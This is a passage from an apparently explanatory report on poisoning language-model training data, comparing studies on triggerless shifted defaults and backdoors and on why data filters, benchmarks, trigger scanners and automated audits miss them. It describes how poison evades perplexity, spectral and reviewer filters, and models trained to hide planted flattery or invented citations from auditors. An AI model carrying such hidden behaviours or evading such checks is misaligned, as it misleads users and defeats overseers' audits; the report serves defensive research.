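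Sun and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to dilution as well, because training all the parameters spreads the effect of the poison more thinly. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for that training. The learning rate strongly affected the GPT-3.5 Turbo results, so it may account for much of the difference here.

Success rates also varied by task, averaging 38.8% for poems, 22.0% for expanding a summary into a story and 12.3% for building a story around given facts. Poem requests averaged three words and fact-based requests 56, so the poem requests left far more for the model to decide. In a small test on the fact-based task, using 20 poisoned examples instead of 10 raised the success rate for a planted person's name from 4.8% to 28.6%. Under the frequency formula, doubling the examples could at most double the rate, so this larger increase suggests that 10 examples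 were just short of the minimum for that task.

### Model size

The two largest comparisons of model size seem to disagree. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* found larger models more susceptible, while Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship between model size and attack success across 864 combinations of model, task and attack type.

*Scaling Trends* and Sun and colleagues compare models differently. *Scaling Trends* compared 24 models within eight families, so that differences between developers would not hide the effect of size. For the answers about Biden, the estimated effect of going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters is about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Gemma-2 family, however, larger models were less susceptible. Sun and colleagues grouped models from different families into small, medium and large, and both large models were from the Qwen-2 family.

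Within families, their results for poems look much like those of *Scaling Trends*.

| Family | Average success rate by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 30.1% (3B), 37.1% (7B), 52.2% (14B), 47.6% (32B) |
| Qwen-3 | 33.7% (4B), 46.5% (8B) |
| Llama 3 | 41.6% (3B), 43.8% (8B) |
| Gemma-2 | 38.4% (2B), 35.8% (9B) |

The rate mostly rises with size, and Gemma-2 is again the exception. The differences for Llama and Gemma-2 are small enough to be due to chance, because results varied by up to 7 points when the researchers repeated the experiment with different data. Draganov and colleagues also found that the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 shifted towards more of the 30 public figures than the two smaller versions.

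Larger models are therefore probably somewhat easier to poison, but size matters less than the design of the poisoned examples. None of these experiments used an open model with more than 72 billion parameters.

### Why benchmark scores barely move

A poison that changes a default in a third of cases can leave a model's general test scores almost unchanged. One reason is that general tests rarely include questions about the default. A second reason comes from a result that Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. The result is easiest to understand for a model with a single parameter θ.

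Suppose training on clean data ends at the value θ₀ where the loss on clean data is lowest. Close to that point, the loss curve is shaped like the bottom of a bowl:

clean loss ≈ lowest clean loss + ½h(θ − θ₀)²

Here h measures how steeply the bowl curves. The loss on the poisoned data has its minimum somewhere else, so at θ₀ it still has a slope, g. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, training settles where the two pulls cancel:

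(1 − ε) × h(θ − θ₀) + εg = 0, which gives θ − θ₀ ≈ −εg/h

The parameter has moved in proportion to the poison rate. Putting this shift into the formula for the clean loss gives

rise in clean loss ≈ ½h × (εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h)

The clean loss rises only with the square of the poison rate ε, because it is flat at its minimum, θ₀. The rate of a default behavior is usually not flat there, so it should change roughly in proportion to the shift in θ, and hence to ε. As an invented example, suppose a poison rate of 1% raises the rate of an unsafe default by 10 percentage points and the clean loss by 0.1%. A poison rate of 0.1% would then raise the default's rate by 1 point and the clean loss by only 0.001%.

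Real training does not follow the square law exactly. Halder and colleagues pretrained models with about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters at various poison rates, using poison that contained a trigger. The damage to predictions on clean text followed a power of the poison rate, but the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and over the course of training. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, a tenth of the poison would cause about a thirty-second of the damage, rather than the hundredth given by the square law. Halder and colleagues suggest that the bowl is so nearly flat in some directions that training never reaches the bottom in them. They prove this for a simplified model but present it as a hypothesis for language models.

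Benchmark scores are a different measure from loss, but they changed little in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. Scores on three general benchmarks differed between the original and poisoned models by 1.0 percentage point on average, and by at most 3.4 points.

Fine-tuning on clean data can lower a benchmark score far more than fine-tuning on partly poisoned data. In the paper that reported the 250-document result, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 95% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, before fine-tuning. It scored 50% after training on 1,000 clean examples and 75% when 100 of the 1,000 were poisoned. Scores fell partly because models stopped answering with the letter of an option. Whether a benchmark score falls or holds steady is therefore poor evidence of whether a model was poisoned.

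The square law applies only to small poison rates. Churina and colleagues used poison rates of 10% and above, and their models scored much lower after training than before on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The same kind of training without false statements caused only a modest drop. Their claim that overall performance did not degrade therefore holds only for some tests, mainly those of truthfulness and alignment.

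### Comparing the studies

The table puts the main results side by side, including three from studies of web comments, distillation and user ratings.

| Study | Stage | Trigger | Poison count | Poison rate | Baseline | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Pretraining | Yes | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens (largest model) | Normal text | Perplexity up by more than 200 |
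| The same study, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning | Yes | 50 to 90 examples | 0.05% to 9% of examples | Near 0% | Over 80% |
| Clarke and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Yes | 5,000 examples | 4.8% of examples | 0% | 72.0% |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model | Pretraining | No | About 10,000 comments | 0.001% of tokens | 51% to 57% | Up 11.2 points, then 2.3 after fine-tuning |
| Churina and colleagues | Continual pretraining | No | Half of all statements | 50% of examples | 5% to 9% at a 10% rate | 27% to 33% |
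| Draganov and colleagues | Fine-tuning | No | 2,000 or 4,000 examples | 40% of examples | Near 0% | Equal at both counts |
| Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuning | No | 10 examples | 1% of examples | 0% on other tasks | 38.8% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, teacher model | Fine-tuning | No | 25 examples | 0.25% of examples | 0% | 69.4% |
| Hilel and colleagues, invented animals | Preference tuning | No | 200 ratings | 10% of examples | 5% | 51% to 65% |

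The gibberish result cannot be compared with the others because it measures a rise in perplexity, while they measure shares of answers. The results of Graf and colleagues and of Hilel and colleagues come from tests that compare the probabilities of given answers. The remaining percentages count answers that models wrote, but they measure different behaviors, such as mentioning a year in a poem or giving a false atomic number.

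The poison rates are no easier to compare, because they are shares of different things. The 50% in the experiment on false facts is a share of competing statements. The 1% and 0.25% are shares of datasets that contained little or no competition, so the poison made up nearly all the examples of the targeted task. The 0.001% for web comments is a share of all pretraining text, most of which has nothing to do with car makers or vaccines. To put these figures on one scale, researchers would have to count the clean examples that involve the same choice as the poison and vary that number while keeping the rest of the training data fixed.

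## Why filters on training data miss it

Automatic filters that remove poisoned examples before training rely on some measurable difference between poisoned and clean data, and a trigger usually creates one. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no filter can work without an assumption about what that difference is. After they pasted hats onto cats in an image classifier's training pictures, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to label it a cat. The altered training pictures were plausible and correctly labelled, so they looked like any other pictures with an unusual feature. Some features have the same effect without an attacker. In one standard dataset, adding antlers to a picture makes a classifier more likely to label it a deer.

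Clean code already contains preferences for one library over another, and the poison only makes one of them more common.

### Improbable text

A perplexity filter removes text that a language model predicts badly. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + …] )

A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of poisoned Hindi text, sets its filter's threshold at the 95th percentile of clean text, so the filter wrongly flags about 5% of clean sentences. A trigger made of random characters raises perplexity sharply, but a fluent sentence recommending a printer does not.

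Planted text can read as naturally as clean text. For their 2025 advertising experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues had language models write and revise the planted answers to blend in, and they report that this helps the answers get past perplexity filters. When the researchers later altered the reasoning in chemistry examples, a threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, slightly worse than deleting examples at random.

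The filter can miss poisoned examples even when they contain a trigger. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the filter was allowed to wrongly flag up to 5% of clean examples. The filter found 2.8% of the poisoned examples for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and none of those whose trigger depended on meaning.

The same paper tried removing examples whose loss was still high after two passes of training on the poisoned data. Nearly all the poisoned examples had a lower loss than the clean ones. A developer who knew this could remove low-loss examples instead. But the test compared equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a large dataset would probably contain many clean examples with equally low loss.

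### Unusual word counts

A word-frequency filter divides each word's count in a new dataset by its count in a clean reference dataset and flags examples containing words with a high ratio. Suppose 500 poisoned examples each contain a secret word that never appears in the reference. If the filter treats a count of zero as one, to avoid dividing by zero, the ratio is 500. If the same 500 examples instead recommend a library that the clean data mentions 50,000 times, the ratio is 1.01, and ordinary changes in the library's popularity could easily shift it by more than that.

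Draganov and colleagues tried such a filter on datasets from earlier research. It caught every example that contained an inserted trigger word. With a reference dataset matched to the attack, it also caught all the facts from Hitler's biography that Betley and colleagues used, but none of the examples in their dataset about Israeli dishes.

### Clusters inside a model

A model represents each example internally as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Examples that share a trigger often lie close together, because the trigger is a strong feature that other examples lack. Some filters sort the points into clusters and look for a suspicious one. Spectral filters find the direction in which the points vary most and remove the examples that lie furthest along it. Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about such a filter can design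 poison that doesn't separate from the clean data.

Without a trigger, the poisoned examples may not separate from the clean ones. A poisoned script that skips the certificate check probably lies among clean scripts that connect to servers, a few of which skip it too. The attacker's examples may still form a cluster if they share a style, but clean examples also cluster by author, topic and source, so the developer would have to work out which clusters are suspicious.

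Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output changes when training includes one more example with that feature. This assumption suits a secret word better than a shifted default. A secret word has no clean examples to counteract it, but thousands of clean examples may involve the same choice as a shifted default, in which case one more poisoned example changes little.

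### When poison leaves no spectral trace

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, ICML 2026) proves that poison can be effective while leaving almost no trace in the curvature of the trained model's loss under small changes to the input.

The proof uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Granziol treats this as an exact model of very wide neural networks. The proof assumes that the poison consists of m nearly identical examples with the same false label, y, and that it dominates the change in the model's prediction for an input containing the trigger. That input lies at a distance r from the poisoned examples, and similarity falls with distance on a scale ℓ. For a common measure of similarity, the results are

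effect on the prediction = y × k × m / (c + m), where k = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

trace = (r² / ℓ⁴) × effect²

Here c grows with the size of the training set and with the penalty against overfitting. k is 0.995 at a distance of one tenth of ℓ and 0.99995 at one hundredth of ℓ. Reducing the distance this much barely changes the effect, but it makes the trace about 100 times smaller. The trace can then fall below the curvature of a clean model, which makes it undetectable. The trace cannot vanish this way in a linear model.

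In Granziol's experiments with deep networks, attacks also began to succeed before the trace became visible. The experiments used small images with triggers and false labels, so neither they nor the proof establishes that triggerless poison in a language model is undetectable. But they do show that the absence of this trace is weak evidence that a model is clean.

The paper also tests a penalty on the model's sensitivity to small changes in the input. In one image experiment, making the penalty ten times stronger cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 7% and the model's accuracy from 81% to 75%. Training five times as long with the stronger penalty brought accuracy back to 79%, but the attack then succeeded 71% of the time.

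### Reviewer models and quality scores

A developer can also have a language model judge whether each example is suitable for training. The model can flag a poisoned example that has a trigger, because it contains an odd phrase or an answer that doesn't fit the request, but a poisoned example without a trigger may be a sensible answer to an ordinary question.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset, then tested whether three anomaly detectors and a reviewer model could find the poisoned ones. The poisoned examples read like normal training data and contained nothing harmful, and most versions of these filters found none of them.

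Reviewer models do better when told what to look for. Given a description, GPT-5.1-mini caught every example in both the Hitler and the Israeli-dishes datasets. But Draganov and colleagues designed an attack that succeeded even against filters built with full knowledge of it.

Pretraining sets are so large that developers mostly filter them with simple rules and quality scores that take little compute, and these depend more on a document's form than on whether it is correct. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested this with code from a service that deliberately feeds faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. They found made-up facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples, but 93.6% of the code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code.

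Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that Common Crawl already contained 564 documents from such services and similar tools, and that FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, contained one page. Because these documents are few and their faults vary, they are unlikely to shift any particular default.

### Faults that lie in the proportions

A filter that checks training examples one at a time can't detect this kind of poisoning, because each example is legitimate on its own. A script may skip the certificate check to reach a test machine, a reviewer may honestly prefer one printer, and a web page may use an old bird name because it quotes an old book. The only fault is how many such examples there are. To detect that, a filter would have to compare their proportion with the right one, which nobody has worked out for most defaults.

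The right proportion of scripts with a security flaw is close to zero, so a developer can delete every flawed script without working out which ones are poisoned. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 clean scripts that connect to a server, and 300 of them skip a security check. By the frequency formula, an attacker would need to add about 3,860 poisoned scripts to raise the rate at which the model skips the check from 3% to 30%. About 93% of the scripts that skip the check would then be poisoned. Deleting them all would remove only 300 clean scripts, but the developer would first have to think of looking for this check.

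Preferences between legitimate products are harder to correct. Deleting all text that favours Citroën would push the model towards Renault. The developer could compare the data with an older dataset, but opinions and market shares also change for ordinary reasons.

Developers can narrow the search by checking the most vulnerable defaults first. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest something similar for attacks on single pictures, assuming that such attacks leave no trace in the data as a whole. The easiest pictures to attack were those that a clean model labelled unreliably during training, and attacks on them succeeded about 94% of the time on average. For reliably labelled pictures, the success rate was as low as 47% for some false labels. With a language model, a developer could start with choices that have few clean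 examples, because these probably take the least poison to shift.

### Why most flagged documents are clean

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 documents are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags 900 poisoned documents and 9,990 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged documents are poisoned. A person checking them would read about 12 documents for each poisoned one, and might not recognise it. If only 10 of the million documents were poisoned, the person would read about 1,100 for each one.

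Deleting everything the filter flags works better. It removes about 1% of the data and reduces the number of poisoned documents from 1,000 to 100. Whether this helps in practice depends on the filter's accuracy. The next table applies measured rates to the same million documents, 0.1% of which are poisoned before filtering. The two rows on trigger words use results from Draganov and colleagues, including how often each filter flagged examples in a separate clean dataset. The perplexity rows use the results described earlier.

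| Filter and poison | Poison caught | Clean data wrongly flagged | Documents flagged | Poisoned share of flagged documents | Poison rate after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 8.3% | 0.010% |
| Word counts, inserted trigger word | 100% | 3.6% | 36,964 | 2.7% | 0% |
| Reviewer model, inserted trigger word | 100% | 7.8% | 78,922 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Perplexity, MMLU examples | 2.8% | 5% | 49,978 | 0.06% | 0.102% |
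| Perplexity, altered reasoning | 15% | 18% | 179,970 | 0.08% | 0.104% |

The tests behind these rates used far smaller datasets, so the figures are only illustrative. When the poison uses an inserted trigger word, deletion removes all of it, along with a moderate amount of clean data. The perplexity filters delete clean examples at a higher rate than poisoned ones, so the remaining data is slightly more poisoned than before.

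Filters also catch poison that is crude or repetitive. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes how dataset owners can plant a hidden behaviour that reveals whether a model was trained on their text. A standard quality classifier rated all the planted texts low quality. The first pretraining study repeated the same short dialogues hundreds of times. If each copy had been a separate document, filters for duplicates would probably have removed most of that poison.

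Ordinary filters reduce a model's exposure to poison even when they don't detect it. They discard most web pages with comments, planted or not, so an attacker has to post many more comments. To get past duplicate filters, the attacker also has to write more varied text.

### Tracing an answer back to its training data

If a developer notices a suspicious answer after training, the next step is to find the examples that caused it. Training data attribution estimates how much each example influenced an answer. *Traceprop* (2026) gives the standard formula, known as an influence function:

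influence of example z on answer t ≈ −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and ∇L(z) is its gradient, which shows how the loss on example z changes with each model parameter. H describes the curvature of the loss. The result estimates how the loss on the answer would change if the example counted for slightly more in training. A negative value means the example made the answer more probable.

Tracing a model's answer back to its training data gives results that are easier to interpret when the poison has a trigger, because only a few training examples contain it. Without a trigger, tracing an answer whose code skips a certificate check turns up clean scripts with the same flaw as well as poisoned ones, and each may have contributed only slightly. The developer would have to add up the influence of many examples over many answers. Tracing also requires a trained model and an answer that someone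 already suspects, so it cannot replace filtering before training.

The calculation takes a lot of computing and memory for large models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so gradients for a million examples would take up 14 petabytes. H would have 49 quintillion entries. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes approximations that make H manageable, but *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls the computing and memory requirements of methods that store gradients prohibitive. It also says that methods based on repeated retraining are infeasible even for moderately sized models.

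*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that doesn't store gradients. The method adjusts one copy of the model to make the suspicious answer more probable and a second copy to make it less probable. It then measures the loss on every training example under both copies and ranks the examples by how much the two losses differ.

As a rule of thumb, measuring the loss on an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Tracing one answer through the whole pretraining set would therefore take about two thirds of the computation used for pretraining. For Olmo 3, tracing it through only the 45 billion tokens used after the base model was finished would take less than 1% of that, so tracing is far more practical for fine-tuning data than for web text.

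The estimates can also be inaccurate. *Traceprop* reports that one established method took 691 seconds for a small image model and scored 0.029, on a scale where 1 means that its predictions perfectly match the results of retraining the model on different data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* checks its results by changing the training data and observing the effect, which is stronger evidence than a ranking. Tracing software is also becoming available for large language models, including the library *dattri-LLM* (2026).

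### Records of where data came from

*Traceprop* points out that existing tracing tools don't connect to records of where the data came from, and tools that keep those records don't estimate influence. A developer with both could add up influence by website, supplier or contractor.

Provenance records also let reviewers compare proportions across contributors, even when they don't know what the right proportion is. Suppose 40 contractors write programming examples, and 39 of them use a certain library in about 10% of their answers, while the other uses it in 80%. That contractor's work deserves a closer look, even if every answer is acceptable. The comparison is less useful if the attacker controls many of the contractors, or if they work on different kinds of task.

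For web text, Graf and colleagues propose three measures that use information about how the text got onto a page:

- Comment-aware extraction separates visitors' comments from the page's main text. The developer can then drop the comments or filter them more strictly, which current filters can't do because they judge whole documents. Dropping them would also lose useful discussion.
- Provenance-aware filtering gives less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
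- Comparing successive crawls of a page reveals comments that have appeared since the last one. Most will be harmless, but many similar additions across old pages would be suspicious.

These measures offer little protection against text on an attacker's own sites, such as those of the Pravda network.

### What official guidance asks for

*AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises developers to keep a signed record of where their data came from and how it has changed. It also asks those who compile datasets to publish a hash for each item, so that users can discard anything that has changed since. Checking hashes would stop the attack in which someone buys an expired domain and replaces its contents. For sites such as Wikipedia, it suggests taking snapshots in random order,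 or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

The guidance also recommends detecting anomalies, removing inaccurate information, and adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. The added data helps against a shifted default only if it involves the same choice as the poisoned examples.

The agencies acknowledge that web crawls are harder to protect, because they have no trusted curators and no original version to compare with. They call filtering malicious data on the scale of a web crawl "a best-effort endeavor". They suggest trusting information only when it appears on many different websites. This would stop an attacker with one site, but a network of 150 domains can make a false claim look widely reported. The agencies also advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until better safeguards exist. Few developers of large language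 models could follow that advice, since they depend on such data.

In later guidance, updated in March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries put more weight on prevention, which they say is often more effective than detection. They ask organisations to quarantine and test outside data before using it, and to keep an AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components that can include the sources of its training data. They also warn that hashes don't reveal changes made before the data was published.

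The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests training several models on different datasets, or on different parts of one dataset, and comparing their outputs. If only the models trained on one supplier's data use a certain library more often than the rest, that data is probably the cause. The developer can notice the difference without knowing how often a model should use the library. The centre acknowledges that this may be too expensive for lower-risk systems. It would be far cheaper with fine-tuning data than with a whole pretraining set.

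## Testing and correcting a finished model

A developer whose filters missed the poison can still test the trained model, but researchers disagree about how well this works when the poison has no trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 poisoned models for testing detection methods. They call one attack the stealthiest because it has no trigger phrase. The models speak badly of Elon Musk whenever a user mentions him. They argue that searching through possible phrases can't find this attack, and that testers won't find it either unless they already suspect Musk is the target.

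In an essay on the integrity of AI systems, Dave Banerjee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy worries less about systematic bias, such as a lean towards the Chinese Communist Party, than about backdoors. He considers such bias relatively easy to detect because it shows up across topics and contexts, so testers can find it by asking repeatedly about politically sensitive subjects.

Banerjee is right about checking for a bias the tester already has in mind. The models in *ToxScreen* were negative in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed Musk, so a couple of dozen questions about him would probably expose any of them. Hughes and colleagues are right about searching without a specific suspicion. The same models were negative at most 3% of the time on other subjects, so those answers give a tester no reason to ask about Musk.

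A tester can ask a backdoored model about the right subject and still miss the backdoor if the prompt lacks the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), models with a backdoor for command-line tasks gave the attacker's planted output in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger.

Political bias is also a favourable example for Banerjee, because testers already have lists of sensitive political questions, while few have lists of printer brands or certificate checks. Banerjee's essay opens with a harder case, a fictional coding agent that introduces security flaws at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code.

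### How trigger-finding scanners work

Much recent work on detection tries to recover the trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that does this without being given the trigger or the planted behaviour. It is based on *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026).

The scanner first prompts the model with special markers from its chat format. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to repeat the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out strings that stand out in this leaked text and scores each one by how it affects the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output far more predictable, because the model gives the attacker's fixed response. Partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have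 to recover the exact string. It outputs a ranked list of likely triggers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low rate of false alarms. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's servers. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models backdoored to write insecure code, where the output varies. The scanner also relies on models leaking memorised poison, and this leak may be faint. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised poison in a backdoored model they had trained themselves.

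The scanner fails on a model with a shifted default because no string switches the behaviour on. The model may repeat some poisoned scripts from memory, but they look like ordinary scripts. The test for predictable output also fails. In the invented certificate example, poisoning raises the unsafe rate from 3% to 30%, which makes the model less predictable here, since the entropy (uncertainty) of that choice rises from 0.19 to 0.88 bits. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) makes the related point that triggers are recoverable because they are anomalous by design, unlike fluent false passages planted in documents that an assistant retrieves.

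A clean result from such a scanner is therefore no evidence about a model's defaults, and only limited evidence about backdoors triggered by a meaning rather than a fixed string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers, for example a statement that the year is 2028, from a model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew what the backdoor did.

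### How many answers a test needs

To find a shifted default, a tester has to count choices. Suppose a clean model makes a certain choice at rate p₁ and the suspect model makes it at rate p₂. To detect the difference, the tester needs about n answers from each model, where

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of z₁ depends on how often the tester will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 for a rate of 5%. The value of z₂ depends on how often the test should catch a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80%. The square brackets contain the random variation in the answers. Telling a rate of 2% from a rate of 4% takes

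n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140 answers from each model.

That test needs few answers when it checks one default. But a tester who doesn't know which default has shifted must check many, and 10,000 checks at the 5% level would produce about 500 false alarms even if the two models were identical. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of checks. This raises z₁ to 4.56, and each model must then give about 4,200 answers for each default, or 42 million in total.

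| Clean rate and shifted rate | Answers per model, one known default | Answers per default, 10,000 defaults | Total per model, 10,000 defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 4,200 | 42 million |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 730 | 7.3 million |
| 3% and 30% | 26 | 96 | 960,000 |

The formula is only approximate for the smallest samples, but the table shows that small shifts require the largest samples to detect. An attacker who only doubles the rate of a rare flaw is therefore much harder to catch than one who makes the flaw common.

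Testing also takes far fewer answers when the tester knows which defaults to check. A company that writes payment software might check only the 20 that matter most to it. By the same formula, finding a shift from 2% to 4% among those 20 would take about 43,000 answers per model, roughly a thousandth of the number needed for the full search.

Even for the full search, money may not be the main obstacle. If each answer had 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $2 (both figures are invented), 42 million answers would cost about $42,000. One answer can also count towards several checks, because a single script may import a library, open a connection and query a database. Drawing up a list of 10,000 defaults, writing varied requests for each and deciding how to score the answers is harder. Collecting more answers won't help if the attacker's target is not on the list.

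The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If the tester sends one request 1,140 times, the answers show only how the model responds to that wording, which may not be typical. The requests need to vary as much as real users' requests do.

With an open-weight model, a tester can sometimes read the probability of the unsafe option at the point in the program where the model chooses. This removes the randomness of sampling answers, but the tester still needs to try many different requests.

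### What to compare the model with

A statistically significant difference between two models does not show that one was poisoned, because clean models also differ. In the test described earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 picked the same service at different rates, with no sign of poisoning. A search through 10,000 defaults would probably find many such differences, and their interpretation would depend on the reference model.

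The most natural reference is an earlier version of the same model. The two versions share much of their training data, so a sudden change in the model's defaults stands out. But such a change may also reflect a real one in the world, such as a library becoming popular. If the planted text was already online when the developer trained the earlier version, both versions may have learned from it. An attacker could also add text slowly, so that the rate of a flaw rises from 3% to 30% over nine versions. Each increase of three percentage points could pass for ordinary drift. Comparing each new version with the same old one would reveal the total change, but not its cause.

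Comparing a model with another company's is a better check on fine-tuning data than on web text, because a saboteur among one company's contractors can't affect a competitor's examples, but both companies may train on the same web crawl. If planted pages in that crawl raise the rate at which both models recommend a certain printer from 10% to 25%, comparing them won't reveal the change. A company that distils its model from a competitor's can also inherit a shifted default.

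Testers can check a model's answers against an external standard instead of comparing them with other models' answers. This works for security flaws, whose rate should be close to zero, and for settled facts, but no standard exists for how often a model should recommend each printer brand. Market share is a poor substitute, because the best-selling printer isn't necessarily the best one for the user. A standard drawn from the web can also contain the same error as the model. Since Wikipedia contributors have cited Pravda sites, a tester who checks answers against Wikipedia may count a planted claim as correct.

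Researchers who study detection often assume that this problem is solved. Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a public model that they take to be clean. Hughes and colleagues consider access to a known clean model unrealistic and do without one, but their tester knows which behaviour to look for. Someone looking for an unknown shift has neither a known clean model nor a specific behaviour to test for.

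### Automated interviews

A developer can have one language model question another instead of writing thousands of requests. Draganov and colleagues tried several such audits on versions of Gemma 3. One version had a planted bias in favour of Ronald Reagan that needed no trigger. Another had a backdoor that made it favour Catholicism when the request hinted at Reagan.

Direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, detected the triggerless shift. A judge model flagged something unusual in 100% of these tests, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. Petri, a tool in which one model questions the model being tested over several turns and another judges the conversation, barely distinguished the poisoned model from the clean one. Supplying the first words of an answer and letting the model continue gave mixed results. Direct questions and supplied openings both did much worse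 on the backdoored version.

These results support Banerjee, but the conditions were favourable because the planted trait was a fondness and the tester asked about favourites. The same questions would probably not reveal a preference for a software library. The 30% rate for the clean model is also high. If one model in 100 were poisoned, a test with these two rates would flag the poisoned model along with about 30 clean ones.

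Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested audits on a larger scale. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or opposing AI regulation, in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, with access to an extra tool in most tests, and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

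| Extra tool | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Many varied prompts with supplied answer openings | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Many varied pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

The agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion just by chatting with the models, because they showed these behaviours in ordinary answers. It identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With the Petri summaries, it identified deference in 41 runs and animal welfare in only 37. Using several methods should therefore find more than using only the one with the best average.

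The tools that generated many varied prompts gained most on models trained on documents describing the models' behaviour. The best tool succeeded on 86.6% of these models when they had the weaker training against confession. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confession. An attacker who plants insecure scripts also teaches by example, so the lower success rates on those models are probably a better guide to how well the tools would detect shifted defaults.

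A reader can recognise flattery in one answer, but would have to compare many answers to notice that the rate of skipped certificate checks had risen from 3% to 30%. Every model in *AuditBench* also had a hidden behaviour to find, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a clean model.

General benchmarks are little help in detecting poisoning because their scores barely change, but Hughes and colleagues found a partial exception. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, poisoned models' scores differed from those of matched clean models by up to 10%. Models with planted negative sentiment scored higher, and models trained to stop refusing harmful requests scored lower. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring this score for signs of tampering. However, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on poisonous fish recipes and found that its TruthfulQA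 score matched the original model's, so an unchanged score does not show that a model is clean.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

A tester with access to a model's internal activity can look for a change without first guessing what to ask. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the same 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words, or added a multiple of it to the model's activity so that its answers moved closer to the subject of the fine-tuning data.

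Researchers gave an agent based on GPT-5 the activation results from 33 models with planted false facts, bad advice or other traits, and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With these results and five prompts to each model, the agent identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method also revealed a fondness for cats in a model that had learned it from lists of numbers, so it can expose a preference that no reader could find in the training data.

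The method worked because the fine-tuning data was narrow. Every example shared a theme, so the model could reduce its training error by keeping that theme active all the time. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject of the planted text. The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

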